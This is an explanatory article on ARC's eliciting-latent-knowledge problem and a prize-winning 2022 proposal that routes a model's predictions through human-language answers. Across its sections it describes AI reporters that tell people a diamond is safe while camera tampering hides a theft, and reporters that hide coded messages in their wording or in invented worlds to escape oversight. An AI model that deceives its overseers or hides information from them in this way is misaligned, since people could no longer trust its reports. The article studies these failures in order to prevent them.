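# Routing a model's understanding through human concepts: a 2022 proposal for eliciting latent knowledge

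## What problem was the proposal written to solve?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report facts that it uses in its predictions but that people cannot see for themselves. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, set out the problem in a technical report in December 2021 and ran a contest for solutions early the next year. One of the winning entries, *ELK contest submission* by Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar of the AI company DeepMind, proposed to let a model make its predictions only from answers to questions in human language. They hoped that honest answers would then be the useful ones. Their colleague Rohin Shah advised them.

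The entry appeared on 14 March 2022, five days after ARC published the contest results, according to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an index page on LessWrong, the forum that carried much of this discussion. Krakovna's forum profile lists her as a research scientist at DeepMind, and all four names appear as authors in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022), a collection of that team's posts. The entry is only a two-minute read because it takes ARC's report for granted, including its story, its vocabulary and its rules for deciding that an idea has failed.

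### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the problem using an imaginary building called the SmartVault. It holds a diamond, and its many sensors and actuators are too complicated for the owner to operate against a skilled thief, so an AI operates them. The AI's core is the predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People judge how good the outcome looks in predicted footage, and another model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences to find one whose footage should look good to them.

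The search isn't limited to plans that protect the diamond. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or that feeds the camera a false picture, produces footage as good as a plan that stops the thief, and the actions may be far too intricate for anyone to follow. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, partly because a capable enough planner might defeat any given set of sensors, and partly because an owner who must keep adding sensors to guard against the vault's own AI is already in a bad position. They also don't count on people declining to build such systems, because if searching for incomprehensible plans works very well, someone may do it despite the risk.

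Their hope rests on the predictor having to forecast the footage correctly. Suppose a plan involves hanging a screen in front of the lens that shows a film of the diamond safely in place. To forecast the footage, the predictor must represent the screen somewhere in its computation. The model "knows" about the tampering only in this thin sense, which implies nothing about awareness or motive. The tampering is also easy to describe in words. An evaluator who could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, and get a truthful "no", could reject the plan without knowing how the trick worked.

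### Two reporters with the same score

To allow such questions, ARC adds a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter shares all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening, but it produces answers instead of footage.

The reporter needs training examples with correct answers, and people can supply those only when they can tell what happened. So ARC first suggests putting a weak AI in charge of the vault, one whose attempts at tampering are all obvious on camera. People label these cases, and training adjusts the reporter to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. A reporter that learns to answer truthfully in these easy cases may also do so in the hard ones.

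Two very different reporters reach the same loss. The direct translator converts the predictor's inferences into human concepts and answers from those. The human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, and predicts what a person would believe after seeing them.

One case in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) shows when the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers. A robber tries to steal the diamond behind a screen that plays a film of the undisturbed room. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up entirely between two frames of the video. In the first nine attempts the camera records the screen going up, a person watching would conclude that the diamond is gone, and both reporters give that answer. On the tenth the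 footage looks normal. The direct translator still answers that the diamond is gone, since little in the room has changed from the previous attempt, while the human simulator abruptly switches to answering that it is there.

If the training set contains only attempts like the first nine, no label in it distinguishes the two reporters, and it isn't obvious which one training would find. Errors in the labels make the human simulator more likely, because it reproduces the labellers' mistakes and so scores better than a reporter that answers correctly. A vault with the human simulator is no safer than one with no reporter, because the search still favours plans that fool the viewer, and the simulator would report that those plans worked.

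*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (Towards_Keeperhood, 2022), a post by a pseudonymous forum author, argues that the bad reporter has learned to work out answers from the footage, much as people do, because that was easier than learning to read the predictor. On this account, what it learned from human-level questions doesn't extend to harder ones. The post rejects the idea, suggested by the name "human simulator", that the reporter is trying to please people. This is a useful correction when the labels are perfect, but training on flawed labels rewards copying people's errors, so the reporter might still learn to imitate the labellers literally.

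### The builder and the breaker

ARC tests ideas, usually on paper, in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally and how people label the data. The builder says what a good reporter would look like in that case, and the breaker describes a bad one that training could produce instead. The builder may object that the scenario is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter. If the objection fails, the strategy fails too, even if the scenario is unlikely.

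Most of ARC's test cases suppose that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by arrows that show which depends on which. Given the values of some variables (the footage so far, the actions), one can compute the probabilities of the rest. Christiano and colleagues expect real models to be much messier, but they argue that a predictor could work this way, at least in part, and that it would be odd for a method to work on messy models but fail on this simpler case.

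The breaker's counterexample must include a model that understands the question, gives an answer that is plainly wrong about something concrete, and knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest evidence that the model knows is that it correctly predicts an event's visible effects while its reporter answers that the event didn't happen. Cases where people might disagree about whether something counts as tampering don't qualify.

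Christiano and colleagues insist on the worst case because they fear that a method which depends on people being able to catch an AI out could break down soon after AI systems overtake people in the relevant field, with little warning and little time to find another. They also think the worst case may be easier to work on, since a thought experiment takes an afternoon and a real experiment may have to wait for models that don't exist yet. But a defeat in this game is very weak evidence of how often a method would fail in use. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) concedes that the situations in its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice".

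### When the concepts don't match

The natural repair for the first strategy is better labels, and ARC plays several rounds on that.

In one approach, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Say the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. A viewer who checks only for numbers 12, 17 and 90 concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this viewer now gets the label wrong, so training can penalize it. But a reporter that simulates someone who checks for all hundred gets the label right, and it will still miss an attack that exploits a property of transistors no human knows about.

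So perhaps AI assistants could teach people more physics. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the procedure that trains the predictor through many small adjustments, may acquire some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than anything resembling human science, in which case human understanding can't catch up with similar resources. In the last round, people skip the science and adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. The breaker points out that the best model might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber".

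That last failure is an ontology mismatch. An ontology, in this literature, is the set of basic concepts a person or model uses to describe the world. In ARC's simplest example, a person tracks the diamond's location with a few possible values, such as inside the vault, in a robber's pack, or out of the country. The predictor might instead have a variable for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is at that position. Translation is easy in this case, because it only requires finding the position that contains the diamond and reporting which of the person's categories that position falls under. More generally, each human variable h is some function f of the predictor's variables, and the direct translator is the collection of these functions.

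Ontology identification is the task of finding the correspondence between a model's concepts and human ones when nobody knows it beforehand. The task gets harder the more the two sets of concepts differ. A model that represents the world as atoms needs a longer translation than one that represents it as solid objects, and a model that uses fields needs a longer one still. A model's concepts can also be higher-level than human ones, as when it forecasts social trends from principles about memes without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, where neither set of concepts is simply a higher- or lower-level version of the other.

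In 2021 Christiano and colleagues couldn't say whether ontology identification made up half of the remaining difficulty of ELK or a twentieth. Krakovna, in a forum comment on a list of reasons for pessimism about AI, disagreed with the claim that an advanced system would have completely alien concepts. She cited the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that very different learners settle on similar high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. If she is right, extreme mismatches between human and model concepts may never arise, and a method that fails only on those could still be worth having. Such a method would earn no credit in ARC's game. Her entry with Varma and Kumar nonetheless addresses the problem on ARC's terms. Its stated aim is to deal with ontology identification by restricting the model to human concepts when it makes predictions.

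### Regularisers and entropy

If labels can't separate the two reporters, training needs some other reason to prefer the honest one. A regulariser is a penalty added to the training objective to favour one kind of solution over another. Training then minimises

loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Between two reporters with equal loss, the one with the smaller penalty wins.

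ARC's first candidate is a penalty on complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, whereas the direct translator needs only something like a dictionary, so the translator should be simpler. The breaker replies that the human model has a fixed size, while the dictionary can keep growing as the predictor grows. For a large enough predictor, the penalty therefore favors the simulator, which is the wrong reporter. A penalty on computing time has much the same problem, but Christiano and colleagues found it more hopeful because the translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done, while the simulator must do its own. They left open whether this penalty would work.

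Another family of ideas turns on how much the answers tell. Entropy is the average information in an answer, measured in bits. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information if "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and about 0.08 bits if the answer is "yes" 99 times in 100. The two reporters' answers add different amounts of information to the footage. The same footage could come from a world where the diamond is safe or one where a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds, so its answer adds nothing. The direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second, which adds a full bit if the two worlds are equally likely.

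Several contestants suggested versions of rewarding reporters for varied answers, but the Alignment Research Center already had a counterexample. A reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick some world that fits the footage, then describe that world. Its answers vary widely but have no connection with where the diamond is. A reward for information therefore has to depend on whether the information is useful. In the design of Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, information counts as useful if it helps predict the rest of the video.

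## How would the proposal make a model reason in human concepts?

ARC adds its reporter to a predictor that already works, so training on footage doesn't shape the reporter's answers. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar instead put the reporter in the middle of the predictor, so the model can't forecast the video without it.

### A model in two halves

They write the two halves as functions:

Obs → (Q → A)

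(Q → A) → Prediction

The upper line is the reporter. Obs stands for the observations, which in the vault would have to include the first half of the video and the planned actions. The reporter returns a function that gives an answer A to any question Q about one particular run of the vault.

The lower line is the part that makes the forecast. The entry mostly calls it "the predictor" but also "the decoder", which avoids confusion with ARC's predictor. The decoder outputs questions, receives the answers and produces the second half of the video. It can't access the first half or anything inside the reporter.

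The answers are therefore a bottleneck, because all the information used for a prediction must pass through them. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar compare the design to an encoder-decoder, a common arrangement in which one network compresses its input into an internal code and another network works from that code. Normally the code can be any set of numbers that works well for the task, but here it has to support questions and answers in natural language. They suggest that one way to arrange this is to feed the code to a language model that must then do well on questions about the observed scene, while the decoder still gets only the answers.

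Only the reporter's output has to be in human concepts. Internally, the reporter can learn to model the world using any concepts. But what it works out internally can improve the forecast only if the reporter expresses it as an answer in human terms. Because the model needs this translation to predict well, training has to solve ontology identification.

### Training and use

Most of the training is ordinary supervised learning. The model gets the first half of a recorded video and forecasts the rest. Training then adjusts both halves of the model to bring the forecast closer to what the camera recorded. This needs no human labels, since the recording supplies the right answer.

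The decoder also has to learn which questions to ask. It chooses each question in light of the earlier answers, so it is trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). The reward comes from the same video loss, and a series of questions scores well if it leads to a good forecast.

Nothing so far gives the words their usual meanings. A reporter that answered "no" whenever the diamond was there and "yes" whenever it was gone would serve equally well, provided the decoder had trained alongside it. The reporter therefore gets extra training on questions that people have answered, which is meant to draw the exchange towards natural language. In the notation for regularisers, training minimises

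video loss + λ × disagreement with human answers.

The entry doesn't propose a value for λ. The labels have a smaller role than in ARC's first strategy. They only need to establish the language, and the video loss is supposed to separate the direct translator from the human simulator. A large λ could interfere with this by giving more weight to the labellers' mistakes, so the labels should come from scenes that people understand.

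The finished system takes no actions in the vault. As in ARC's scheme, a search procedure would propose plans, and people would give the system's reporter the current footage and each plan's actions, then question it about the plan. The decoder is hardly needed by this stage, because its main purpose was to reward honest answers during training.

### Why honest answers should win

The argument begins with the premise that the decoder sees only answers. This is true by construction, as long as the answers carry nothing beyond their plain meaning, such as a hidden code.

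The next premise is that some training videos are impossible to forecast well without understanding the scene better than a person could. Such understanding can still be expressed in human language, since "there is a screen in front of the camera" is an ordinary sentence even when no person could have detected the screen. The direct translator reports such facts. The authors assume it is a "lossless projection" of the world model onto human concepts, which must mean that it keeps everything those concepts can express and drops the rest.

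A human simulator, by contrast, answers with what a person would conclude, so its answers leave out whatever the person would miss. On the difficult videos, its decoder therefore makes worse forecasts and the loss is higher, which should lead training to move the model towards the direct translator. The appeal of this method over a penalty on complexity or computing time is that it favours the translator for giving the decoder more information about the rest of the film, even if the translator is more complex or slower than the simulator.

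An example with invented numbers shows how large the incentive could be. Suppose that in one of every four runs, a thief hangs up a screen showing the diamond in place and takes the diamond. The camera doesn't catch the screen going up, so the first half of the video looks the same in every run. In the second half of the theft runs, the screen tears (a detail from Christiano and colleagues) and the camera shows an empty pedestal. Nothing else about the video is uncertain, and the decoder has to answer only one question, whether the diamond is there.

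A person who has watched the first half would see nothing wrong, so a human simulator that imitates this person answers "yes, the diamond is there" every time. The decoder can do no better than give the tear a probability of one in four, which leaves it with an uncertainty of

H = −(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4) ≈ 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits.

The direct translator answers "no" in exactly the runs where the screen will tear, which leaves the decoder with no uncertainty. If the loss is measured in bits, honesty lowers it by 0.81 bits per run, which creates strong training pressure toward honesty over thousands of videos.

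The advantage of honesty shrinks quickly if tampering is seldom visible. Suppose the screen tears in only one tampered run out of ten, or one run in forty overall. The simulator's constant "yes" now leaves about 0.17 bits of uncertainty about whether the screen will tear. The translator's "yes" leaves none, but its "no" leaves 0.47 bits, because the decoder still can't predict whether the screen will tear. A "no" comes up a quarter of the time, so the average is about 0.12 bits and the advantage falls to 0.05. In general, the advantage depends on the mutual information between an answer and the rest of the video, which is the number of bits that knowing one saves in predicting the other.

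If the screen never tears, the second half of the video looks the same in every run. Both reporters then leave the decoder with zero uncertainty, so the video loss no longer gives either an advantage. The vault's owner has most reason to fear this case, and the contest rules expressly allowed it. The Alignment Research Center's list of situations that a proposal must handle includes tampering that cuts the camera and actuators off from the world and replaces them with a convincing simulation, so that no later action exposes it.

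A reporter that learned to be honest about torn screens might in practice stay honest about intact ones. But the same list allows for undetectable tampering that has nothing recognisably in common with the detectable kind. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes an extreme case, in which an AI installs a device that cuts the power to its own motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a fingerprint fixed in advance. Changing any one of those actions prevents the tampering instead of making it visible, so the reporter has no nearly identical visible case to learn from.

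### Useful without being honest

The argument also assumes that the most useful answers are the honest ones, which can be false even when no answer contains a hidden code. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar describe one way their own proposal could fail like this. The reporter could become a human simulator, and the decoder could ask it basic questions like "what was the input".

A human simulator can answer those questions correctly, since people can see what is in the footage. With enough answers, the decoder can reconstruct the first half of the video and the planned actions, which is everything the reporter had. It can then do its own superhuman reasoning, in its own concepts, after the bottleneck. Its forecast is excellent, but when a person asks about the diamond, the simulator still answers that it is there. Whether this works depends on how many questions the decoder can ask. A crude black-and-white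 frame of 100 by 100 points takes ten thousand yes-or-no questions, so a tight limit would rule out copying the picture point by point, though the decoder might still get a good verbal description of it. The suggested remedies are penalties on the answers and on questions that don't resemble human ones.

Another failure comes from a strategy that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considered separately, which rewards a reporter for answers that help a human predict future video. ARC objected that the human simulator has already forecast the whole video to answer, so its answers may help a person more than honest ones would. If a screen will hide the theft for good and the camera will show a diamond, someone told that the diamond is safe will predict the video correctly, while someone told that it is gone will wrongly expect an empty pedestal.

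ARC didn't direct this objection at the entry by Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, and it needs some adjustment to fit. Their decoder can learn that "the diamond is gone" often goes with footage of a diamond, so honest answers needn't mislead it as they might a person with fixed expectations. But a simulator that forecasts the film first does remove the advantage of honesty in the invented example. It answers as a person would after seeing the entire video, so it answers "no" in the runs where the screen will tear, which leaves the decoder with no uncertainty. When only one screen in ten tears, and the reporter can predict which, this simulator does better than the translator on the single question about the diamond, because its "no" always means a tear. If the decoder also gets an answer to whether the screen will tear, the translator can match the simulator but not beat it.

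This is a serious problem for the premise that a human simulator loses the superhuman understanding. A simulator that forecasts the video uses the world model fully, then leaves out only the facts that the video will never reveal. The labels would fit different kinds of simulator depending on how much the labellers have seen. In ARC's original setup, they watch the entire video, so the labels fit the simulator that forecasts it.

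A reporter needs extra computation to forecast the film, and one could try to penalise that. The Alignment Research Center replied that this leads back to cases in which a model can tell that tampering will succeed before it knows the truth. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the model has worked out that the camera is rigged, it can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A simulator can answer at that point, while an honest reporter has to keep computing.

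### Borrowing a simulated person's thinking

Alex Turner's *ELK Proposal*, subtitled "Thinking Via A Human Imitator", also tries to make honest translation necessary for good predictions, but it has the AI use a simulated human mind. Turner supposes that the AI and the person both reason with Bayes nets, and that the designer has a perfect copy of the human's net, which stays fixed during training. The AI has n steps to predict the video, and a fraction p of them take place in the human net. If p = 1/3, the AI thinks for n/3 steps, an encoder writes its findings into the human net, the human net runs for n/3 steps, and a decoder carries the results back to the AI for the last n/3. At the end, the same encoder writes the AI's final state into the human net, where a reporter reads off answers to people's questions.

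If the encoder only simulated what a person would believe from the video, the human net's share of the time would be wasted, because the AI would get back nothing it hadn't already worked out. With a faithful translation, the AI should get some useful thinking in return. But the AI keeps its own internal state throughout and can ignore what the human net sends back. Turner would even set p to zero after training, so that the AI does all the thinking and the human net is used only for reporting. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar can't switch off their bottleneck, because the answers are all their decoder has to forecast from.

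Turner also had to stop the encoder from translating faithfully when the AI needs help but simulating a person when it is time to report. Turner therefore varied p and the time of the handover at random, so that the encoder can't tell the two situations apart. The design by Krakovna, Varma and Kumar could have a similar problem. If the decoder's questions look different from people's, the reporter could answer the decoder truthfully but answer people as a human simulator would. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar penalize unnatural questions for a different reason, but the penalty should also make this harder.

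The Alignment Research Center received contest entries close to Turner's idea, in which the predictor hands part of its work to an AI that reasons within the human's model of the world. The center gave a counterexample in which the reporter helps the predictor without translating honestly. If the predictor needs the result of some computation C, the reporter can describe an imaginary world where a computer in the corner runs C and everything that happens next depends on the output. The human-style reasoner then works out C and the predictor gets the result, even though the description has almost nothing to do with what is happening in the vault.

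This objection is weaker against the design of Krakovna, Varma and Kumar. In their design, the answers go to a decoder that can learn to reason in any way, so tricking a human-style reasoner into doing the work would gain little. The objection could matter more in the version where the reporter passes its code to a language model. If that model reasons in human terms, a made-up story might get it to do useful computation, and the answers would then describe the story.

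Turner came to a similar view of the human imitator. A commenter on *ELK Proposal* asked why the AI wouldn't just show the simulated person several video clips and ask which looked most realistic, without revealing anything it had inferred about the diamond. Turner replied that the architecture would produce exactly this. In the post, Turner also accepts a more precise counterexample from Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. Hubinger's encoder works out what imaginary cameras in the room would show and gives those pictures to the human net. On the training cases the pictures are accurate, so the human net's thinking helps about as much as it would after a direct translation. In other cases the tampering would also have faked the imaginary cameras' pictures. The AI has inferred that the diamond is gone, but the pictures show it in place, so the reporter answers that it is safe. Turner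 gave a 90% chance that every simple design has some counterexample of this kind.

This can happen even if the imaginary cameras work properly. The Alignment Research Center had considered asking a model directly for the readings of sensors that nobody had installed. If an AI searches the building for sensors and tampers with every one it finds, it would have tampered with an extra sensor too, so the correct prediction for that sensor is the tampered reading. The Center also imagined many tiny machines that replace the objects in a room with fakes and imitate the result of almost any test. If someone broke an egg, the machines would make the sound of the shell cracking and produce a yolk.

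The design of Krakovna, Varma and Kumar does not rule out a reporter of Hubinger's kind, which would answer in plain language as a person with a thousand extra cameras would. Its answers would agree with the labels wherever people had understood the scene, and would give the decoder far more information than an ordinary human simulator's. But their training offers some protection that Turner's lacks, because it requires videos that people can't understand, while Turner assumed training only on situations that they can. If some of those videos contain tampering that would fool every imaginary camera for a while and then show up on the real one, honest answers still get a lower loss than this reporter's, unless the reporter also predicts what the cameras will eventually show.

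## Why did ARC award it a prize, and what counterexample defeats it?

The Alignment Research Center had published the counterexamples it knew of, and a training strategy could win a prize by handling all of them, even if it didn't solve the problem. The breaker would then have to add something new to the test case to defeat it. Each qualifying entry earned at least $5,000. The top prize of $50,000 was for an idea that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC also offered money for promising ideas it had already thought of, since a major purpose of the contest was to support people who were learning the problem. When it announced the rules, it gave Kumar $3,000 for an earlier proposal.

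The contest drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded $274,000 in all, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, but ARC listed the winners by category, without individual amounts. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had also considered. ARC conceded that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. Going by the rules, ARC must have needed a further assumption to break the strategy for which Krakovna, Varma and Kumar won a prize, and the assumption it made concerns hidden codes.

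### Useful to another AI

ARC put the entry in the category "Train a reporter that is useful to an auxiliary AI", which has sixteen winning entries, more than all the other categories combined. Rewarding a reporter for varied answers fails because it can use the predictor's internal state as a random seed and describe a made-up world. The entries in this category try to fix this by giving the answers to a second AI that has a task, and rewarding the reporter only if its answers help.

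In the most common version, the second AI has to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers its network computes between input and output. The second AI is used only to test the reporter, and the predictor makes its forecasts without it. Other entrants had the second AI predict future observations or do something physical, such as tampering with sensors or defending them.

In Krakovna, Varma and Kumar's version, the second AI is the decoder, and it forecasts the video. If it had to guess the predictor's activations instead, any information about the predictor's state would help, including details that never affect the video and have no name in any human language. The video loss rewards only information that affects what the camera shows, so there should be less to gain from a code. But a model that understands the scene better than people do may still know useful things that are hard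 to put in their words.

The Alignment Research Center finds the general idea most plausible when the second AI has limited computing power. A reporter that uses the activations as a random seed leaves traces of them in its answers, since different seeds give different made-up worlds. But working back from a made-up world to its seed may take far more computation than the second AI has, so those answers would get little reward. This protection is probably weaker in the design of Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, because its two halves train together and could settle on a code that is easy to produce and easy for the decoder to read.

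### Codes in the wording and in the answers

Steganography means hiding a message inside text that looks ordinary. A reporter can do this most simply by varying the wording of an answer without changing its meaning. Suppose there are 16 equally natural ways to say that the diamond is on the pedestal. The choice among them carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so ten such answers carry 40 bits.

Even one bit hidden in the wording of an answer would defeat the argument for honesty. In the earlier example of the tearing screen, the human simulator's constant "yes" left the decoder with 0.81 bits of uncertainty. But the simulator could say "yes, the diamond is there" when the screen won't tear and "yes, it's still there" when it will. The decoder would learn the difference and have no uncertainty left, while a person who asks about the diamond would get a "yes" either way. The labels don't reveal this code,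 because they cover scenes that people understand, and the reporter's answers have the right meaning in those scenes.

Restricting the reporter to a bare "yes" or "no" closes that channel but leaves another. There are many questions whose answers the reporter knows and people don't, and it can answer those however it likes. Suppose the truthful answer to some question is "yes" nine times in ten. Honest answers then carry

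H = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

while a reporter that ignores the truth and uses "yes" and "no" equally often, as signals, can send a full bit. Over twenty questions of this kind, that makes 20 bits against about 9.4. Honest answers match the code's capacity only if the truth is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

The Alignment Research Center considers these channels "essentially always available" and notes that arbitrary conventions for reading the answers are computationally simple, so it didn't count the channels as a substantive new assumption about the world. An entry that these channels could break got an honourable mention but no prize.

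### What the penalties can do

In their entry, Krakovna, Varma and Kumar had already identified steganography as a way the bottleneck could fail. They propose penalising long or high-entropy answers. They also suggest training a separate network to tell the model's questions and answers from human ones, as in a generative adversarial network, and penalising the model whenever that network succeeds.

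A commenter under the post asked how this would work, having gathered from research on emergent communication (the languages that AI systems develop among themselves) that steganography has no simple solution. The reply was that an entropy penalty would discourage spurious variation in the answers, assuming that answers with a hidden message have higher entropy than true ones, but that simple measures like this don't deal with ARC's harder counterexample.

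Even the claim about the simple case looks too strong if it rests on entropy alone. To begin with, the penalty has to measure how much answers vary from scene to scene. If it measured only the randomness of the answer to one scene, a code that always used the same phrase for the same message would have an entropy of zero. Suppose, then, that training minimises

video loss + λ × entropy of the answers across scenes,

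with both terms in bits. An answer with H bits of entropy can't lower the video loss by more than H bits. If λ is above 1, no answer is worth its penalty, and honest answers disappear along with coded ones except where the human labels hold them in place. If λ is below 1, a code pays for itself whenever each of its bits saves more than λ bits of video loss. The penalty removes variation that the decoder doesn't use, but it can leave an efficient code untouched.

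The assumption about entropy can also be false. In the version of the example where only one screen in ten tears, honest answers about the diamond have 0.81 bits of entropy and save the decoder 0.05 bits. A reporter that can predict the tears, and says "no" only when one is coming, gives answers with 0.17 bits of entropy, which save the decoder the full 0.17 bits. The coded answers have less entropy and save more bits, so an entropy penalty favours them at any λ. The code has this advantage only when no plain question would reveal the useful fact.

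The penalty on unnatural language rules out odd phrasings but not ordinary ones. Suppose people use one of the 16 phrasings half the time and spread the other half evenly over the remaining 15. A code that kept to these proportions would look human and still carry about 2.95 bits per answer instead of 4.

Many prize-winning entries tried to limit the information an answer can carry besides its meaning, either by stripping out the wording or by allowing only a few possible answers. Entries also commonly checked answers against one another, so that a reporter couldn't make each one up independently. ARC thought that such measures could make a code much harder to compute. The penalties of Krakovna, Varma and Kumar serve the same purpose as the limits on wording, but their entry has no consistency check. ARC didn't explain its decision on each entry. It gave only honourable mentions to entries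 that simple codes could break, so it presumably judged that this one could withstand them.

### Choosing a world as the code

ARC's harder counterexample takes all these repairs into account. Its reporter, like the one with the random seed, describes a made-up world that fits the footage, so its answers are consistent with one another and with everything people can see. The reporter encodes the message through which made-up world it describes.

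Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the footage is consistent with exactly 1,024 worlds, which people find equally plausible. Training has in effect numbered them from 0 to 1,023. To send the number 700, the reporter describes world 700. The decoder asks enough questions to identify the world, at least ten if the answers are "yes" or "no", and recovers log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Every answer is natural and consistent with the others.

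An entropy penalty does not help here. If people's uncertainty is well calibrated, each of the 1,024 worlds is the real one equally often over many scenes with similar footage. Honest answers then also have 10 bits of entropy, so the penalty is the same for both reporters. But the honest answers record which world is real, and perhaps only 3 of their 10 bits have any bearing on the rest of the video, while all 10 bits of the coded answers can carry information about the video.

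The decoder could get the missing information by asking additional honest questions, as long as human language has words for that information. The code still has an advantage where the reporter's understanding doesn't fit human concepts, or where the decoder receives only a few answers. A penalty on length could therefore strengthen the incentive to use a code, even as it limits how much information the code can carry.

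It is much less certain that a model could run such a code with worlds than with phrasings. Numbering 1,024 worlds is easy, but a realistic scene leaves open far more worlds than anyone could list, and the facts in each depend on one another. A wet floor requires a leak or a spill, and a spill requires someone to have been there. The reporter would have to find a world that carries the right message without breaking any of these connections, and the decoder would have to reverse the process. The Alignment Research Center grants that there may be no tractable way to do this. Its counterexamples are cases where a tractable way exists, and it calls the existence of such cases a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world", so it gave prizes to entries that only this counterexample defeated.

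The easiest cases involve facts unconnected to anything else. What is happening on the far side of the moon doesn't affect any answer about the vault, so a reporter can say anything about it without contradicting itself. Barring plainly irrelevant questions prevents this. In Krakovna, Varma and Kumar's design, the decoder chooses the questions, and the penalty on unnatural ones should exclude some of the irrelevant ones.

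Questions about tampering are different because the vault's owner most needs truthful answers to them. The footage can't settle whether someone has faked the picture, so either answer passes a consistency check. If worlds without tampering are numbered 0 to 511 and worlds with it 512 to 1,023, the reporter can use the answer "nobody tampered with the camera" to mean that the first binary digit of its message is 0, whether or not anyone tampered with it. Once the reporter has claimed that the picture is fake, it can also invent who came in, when they left, and where the diamond is now. A reporter optimized to transmit as much as possible has an incentive to use the answer about tampering for its code.

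In ARC's game this is enough to defeat the whole category, however seldom training would find such a code.

### Cunningham's defence

Hoagy Cunningham, who won a prize in the same category, proposed a design similar to Krakovna, Varma and Kumar's. Cunningham's AI would regularly have to turn its internal state into notes that people can understand, and then continue from the notes. Cunningham agreed that the biggest flaw is that the notes could contain a hidden code, and offered several defences.

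A separate model called the Synonymizer rewrites each note in different words with the same meaning, to keep the wording from carrying a code. This seems sounder than an entropy penalty, because the model may still vary its wording if the benefit outweighs the penalty, while a good rewriter removes the original wording before the message arrives. To handle irrelevant facts, like those about the moon, Cunningham would train the model to return an uninformative response when a note has no bearing on the task.

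The defence against the harder code is to train several AIs from different starting points and on somewhat different data. Each would probably develop its own code, since the choice of which made-up detail stands for which message is arbitrary. If the AIs swap notes during training, they can still read the notes' ordinary meaning but not each other's private codes. Cunningham expected the AIs to converge on a shared code eventually, but thought swapping would still greatly reduce how much they could hide.

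That is an obstacle to an arbitrary numbering of worlds, and one could add it to the design of Krakovna, Varma and Kumar by shuffling reporters and decoders between runs. But it would only slow agreement on a code, because AIs that forecast better when they understand one another have the same incentive to agree on one as two halves of a single model. In a worst-case argument, the breaker can assume they have had time to agree.

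For knowledge that human language can't express, Cunningham suggested giving the model a few "free bits" outside language. The model would presumably use them for the most important information it couldn't put into words, and researchers could then concentrate on working out what those few bits meant. Researchers would know where to look for some of the hidden information, but the model could still hide the rest elsewhere.

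### Where ARC took the problem

ARC then looked for a method that doesn't depend on a reporter's answers. Christiano described one in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022. It starts with situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there, and looks for an explanation of how the model's internal workings lead it to predict that appearance. When the model later predicts a picture of the diamond, one checks whether the same explanation still holds. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, that explanation fails, even if the fake is a perfect copy. The method uses no answers in which a reporter could hide a message, but Christiano warned that there was "a good chance" that finding the explanations would prove impossible.

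An alarm that goes off at anything abnormal also falls short of what ELK requires. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* shows why with a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Two sensors often fire 100 steps apart because a glider has passed from one to the other, and a model that predicts the sensors must represent gliders in some form. If a structure that emits gliders forms on the grid, the sensors fire because of real gliders, but the method as first described would flag them as abnormal because of their unusual origin. ARC suggested identifying the latest common cause of both signals instead, but wasn't sure this would work.

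ELK was still one of two central problems in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, ARC turned in 2025 to the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher's account from 2026, describes anomaly detection as optional and "on the back burner", because nobody has managed to state the hope behind it as a precise conjecture.

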